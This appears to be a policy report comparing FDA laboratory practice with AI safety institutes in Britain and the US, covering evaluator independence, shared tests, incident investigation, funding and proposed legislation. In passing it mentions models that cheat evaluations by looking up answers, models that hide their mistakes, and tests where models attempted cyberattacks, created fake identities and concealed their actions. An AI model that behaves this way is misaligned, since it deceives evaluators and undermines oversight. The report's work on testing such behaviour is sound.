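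Some of CAISSI's duties fit badly with impartial testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the center industry's main point of contact in the government and assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." An evaluator with that job has a reason to find American models safe. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the government had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised further concerns about the center's independence.

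Other agencies do the classified testing. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, security agencies are developing classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before the first outside partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no technical experts outside this process can catch its errors.

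### Earlier comparisons with FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared FDA regulation with AI regulation in detail in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended requiring AI developers to satisfy a regulator at several stages, as drug and device makers do. It also said regulators should be able to examine important safety evidence directly, with help from outside evaluators, and that companies should pay mandatory fees toward this.

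In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, argued that FDA's approval rules had produced a great deal of knowledge about drugs that companies would not otherwise have gathered. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that it is hard to define the product when a company keeps changing a model and others build on it, and that nobody can list the possible harms in advance. They thought better testing methods might reduce some of these problems.

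By 2026 the debate had moved on to specific powers and budgets. IFP wanted a bigger American center. The Federation of American Scientists based its model on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud software, in which outside assessors test the software and the government decides whether to approve it.

These comparisons are mainly about FDA's power over companies. The agency's laboratories may be more relevant to the institutes as they are now. Unlike most FDA reviewers, AISI and CAISI run tests themselves, so they have more in common with CDER's drug-testing laboratory in St. Louis, or with CBER's researcher-reviewers, than with the people who approve most new drugs.

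### Combining research and evaluation

AISI does both jobs, as CBER does. CBER's experience is a reason for AISI to keep doing both, because scientists who had built difficult tests could judge or repair them quickly, as with the H7N9 vaccine. AI evaluators need this skill even more, since they have few established tests.

CBER also shows the risk of conflicts of interest. Its scientists may judge products that compete with their own inventions. AISI faces a similar risk because it helps companies improve the safety of models that it then tests. Someone who worked on a safeguard shouldn't be the only person to decide whether it is good enough, so AISI could have a second team check the result, ideally one that has never advised the company.

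CBER never measured whether doing research made its reviewers better. An AI institute could find out more easily, because it can give identical copies of a model to two teams. Suppose one team does research and the other only evaluates, and they look separately for ways around a model's safeguards. If the first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

number of flaws ≈ (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

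Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five would remain. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The first team did better, though the institute would need to repeat the comparison on several models before crediting its research.

### Shared tests and reference models

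The gene-testing consortium led by NCTR found that outsiders would voluntarily use good reference samples, especially ones with many published results. Inspect could become similarly useful, but sharing software isn't enough to make results comparable, because two laboratories may give a model different tools or numbers of attempts.

An open-weight model could serve as a reference standard because every laboratory can have an exact copy. Suppose two institutes give it the same tasks, and one scores it at 40 percent and the other at 50 percent. The difference must come from how they ran the test or from chance. If the first institute then scores one company's secret model at 60 percent and the second scores another company's at 70 percent, they have no good evidence that the second model is more capable.

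The consortium also hid control questions among its real ones. An AI institute could do this by training one copy of a model to misbehave in a known way and leaving another copy unchanged. A good test should flag the first copy but not the second.

The heparin case shows the risk of relying on a single test, because the contaminant passed the official test by producing the effect it measured. Similarly, a model that looks up a published solution online may get the same score as one that solves the problem. An article on CAISI's research blog discusses this kind of cheating. An institute should therefore read records of what the model did as well as its score, and use several tests chosen so that a cheat that fools one is unlikely to fool the others.

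Like the standards for influenza vaccine, the tasks also need regular replacement, because models improve and their training data may include the answers. This is a good job for a government institute because competing companies would all benefit from it. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported a British plan to publish best practice on evaluation at a July meeting of AI security institutes, so countries may already be sharing some of this work.

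### Investigating incidents

FDA's laboratories were most useful after something had gone wrong. In the ranitidine case, the chemists' existing work on nitrosamines helped. An AI institute that wants to investigate an accident needs people who already study how models fail. AISI has some such people, and Eastern Eye describes tests in which models, without being instructed to, attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing.

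An investigator also needs evidence. Heparin companies could work out when the contamination began because they had kept old samples. For AI, the equivalent evidence is the exact version of the model, its instructions and a full record of its actions. A company may replace the model within weeks, and an institute that relies on agreements can't make the company keep the old version or hand over the records.

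*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October 2026 to report incidents. CAISSI's published duties don't include investigating those incidents. FDA's record suggests giving one institute that job before an emergency, along with a right to records and a list of outside experts. The institute should also check those experts for conflicts of interest in advance, which FDA failed to do with heparin.

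### What an institute can learn from several companies

The FDA's modellers learned more about schizophrenia trials by pooling data from competing drug companies, and AISI may be able to do something similar. It says it has privileged access to several companies' methods for developing models. If models from three companies all hide mistakes after similar training, AISI might notice the pattern before any of the companies does.

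Such access is less useful if the institute can't act on what it learns. The FDA is still asking Congress for wider power to share what companies report about nitrosamines. An AI institute could write a similar power into its agreements with companies from the start. If evaluators found a weakness in one company's model that was likely to affect its rivals too, the agreement would let them warn those rivals without naming the company or describing its model.

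Companies also decide which models to submit to AISI, so it can miss what they withhold, just as FDA's program for new manufacturing methods can. A company may submit a model it plans to sell and say nothing about a stronger one that its own staff use.

### Paying for the research

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that AI developers pay fees for evaluations. Research could lose funding under that arrangement, as it did at the FDA when drug fees stopped covering it. A government that wants its institute to keep doing research should give that research a separate budget, so that the institute can't spend the money on a backlog of model tests.

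In-kind support can also create dependence. Britain is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be a sensible way to stretch public money, but a laboratory that needs free use of a company's models has a reason to avoid annoying that company.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug company needs FDA's approval, so it has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions. An AI company that gets an awkward question from AISI can refuse to answer or stop sending models. The events of September 2026 showed that the US government could also interrupt the testing. AISI could not have made up for the lack of access to a model by doing more research.

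Cooperation with the government is less optional for American companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. But this power lies with the White House and the security agencies, not with CAISSI. CAISSI is in some ways like NCTR, a research center whose staff advise decision-makers elsewhere. For CAISSI's work to matter, it needs regular contact with the people who make the decisions.

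Speed is another large difference. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, worries most about how fast AI moves compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The executive order's 30 days are shorter than the 30 business days CBER allows itself to clear one batch of an already approved vaccine. If a company replaces its model every four months, it will have done so three times before a test that takes a year to develop is ready. NCTR's best work, such as the megamouse experiment, took years, and an AI institute could justify a project that long only if its results would still apply to quite different models.

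The FDA can buy the same instruments as a drug company, or use a university's, as it did with heparin. No university has as much computing power as a leading AI company, so an AI safety institute that lacks computing power can't make up the difference by using a university's. It can still test a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one, but it may have to do so on the company's machines, where the company's staff could see the test questions. The institute would do better to research test methods and open-weight models than to repeat the companies' largest experiments.

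An AI institute has an advantage over FDA because it can run a test thousands of times on copies of one model, without risking harm to patients or waiting two years for a rat study. It can therefore learn quickly whether its tests are any good, which FDA often can't.

### Proposals for stronger powers

The European Commission already has powers closer to FDA's. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and seek access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need its approval before releasing a model, and the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, whereas FDA's control over a new drug begins before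 the first human trial.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | The company, and FDA reanalyzes the data | Approval required |
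| European Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is most like FDA's approval system, but the SAFE AI Act would make the most use of government scientists. It would put them inside companies, much as the government sent a scientist to each polio vaccine plant after the Cutter incident. They would see failed tests and abandoned versions that a company might leave out of a report. They might also come to identify with the company, so the government should rotate them.

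SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, a power with no obvious equivalent at FDA. Setting such a limit would require evaluators who understand both the research and the finished model.

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is timing. The commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, the secretary would have to rely largely on existing government expertise. Congress could reduce this problem by expanding CAISSI now, before deciding what powers a regulator should have.

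Britain has no such law. Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and urges the government to deliver them. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would give AISI more secure access than its agreements do, although a company could respond by delaying its British release.

### The case for universities and private evaluators

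When Britain founded its institute, some critics expected it to duplicate companies' work or slow innovation. A stronger objection now is that politicians can interfere with government evaluators. If the White House can redirect CAISI's staff or delay AISI's access, a university or an independent testing group may be freer to publish an unwelcome result. They can also often hire faster and pay more than a government.

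The FDA's record gives some support to the view that outside researchers can do much of this work. A pharmacy first reported NDMA in ranitidine, university doctors exposed the extent of the errors in pulse oximeters, and outside chemists did much of the work on contaminated heparin. Outsiders can also run many useful AI experiments without permission, because open-weight models are available to everyone.

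For the most advanced models, though, outside auditors need the company's consent, just as AISI does. They also have a reason to be lenient when the company that pays them can replace them. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

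The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. This would avoid much of the conflict of interest and spare the government from building every laboratory itself. But the government would still need expert staff, as the heparin case showed. An agency that receives a technical report on a dangerous model will need someone who can tell whether the assessors ran the right tests.

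AISI's grants are a reasonable way to divide the work. Universities can do research that needs only public models, and the institute can keep its own scientists for work that requires companies' secrets, classified information or results before an upcoming model release.
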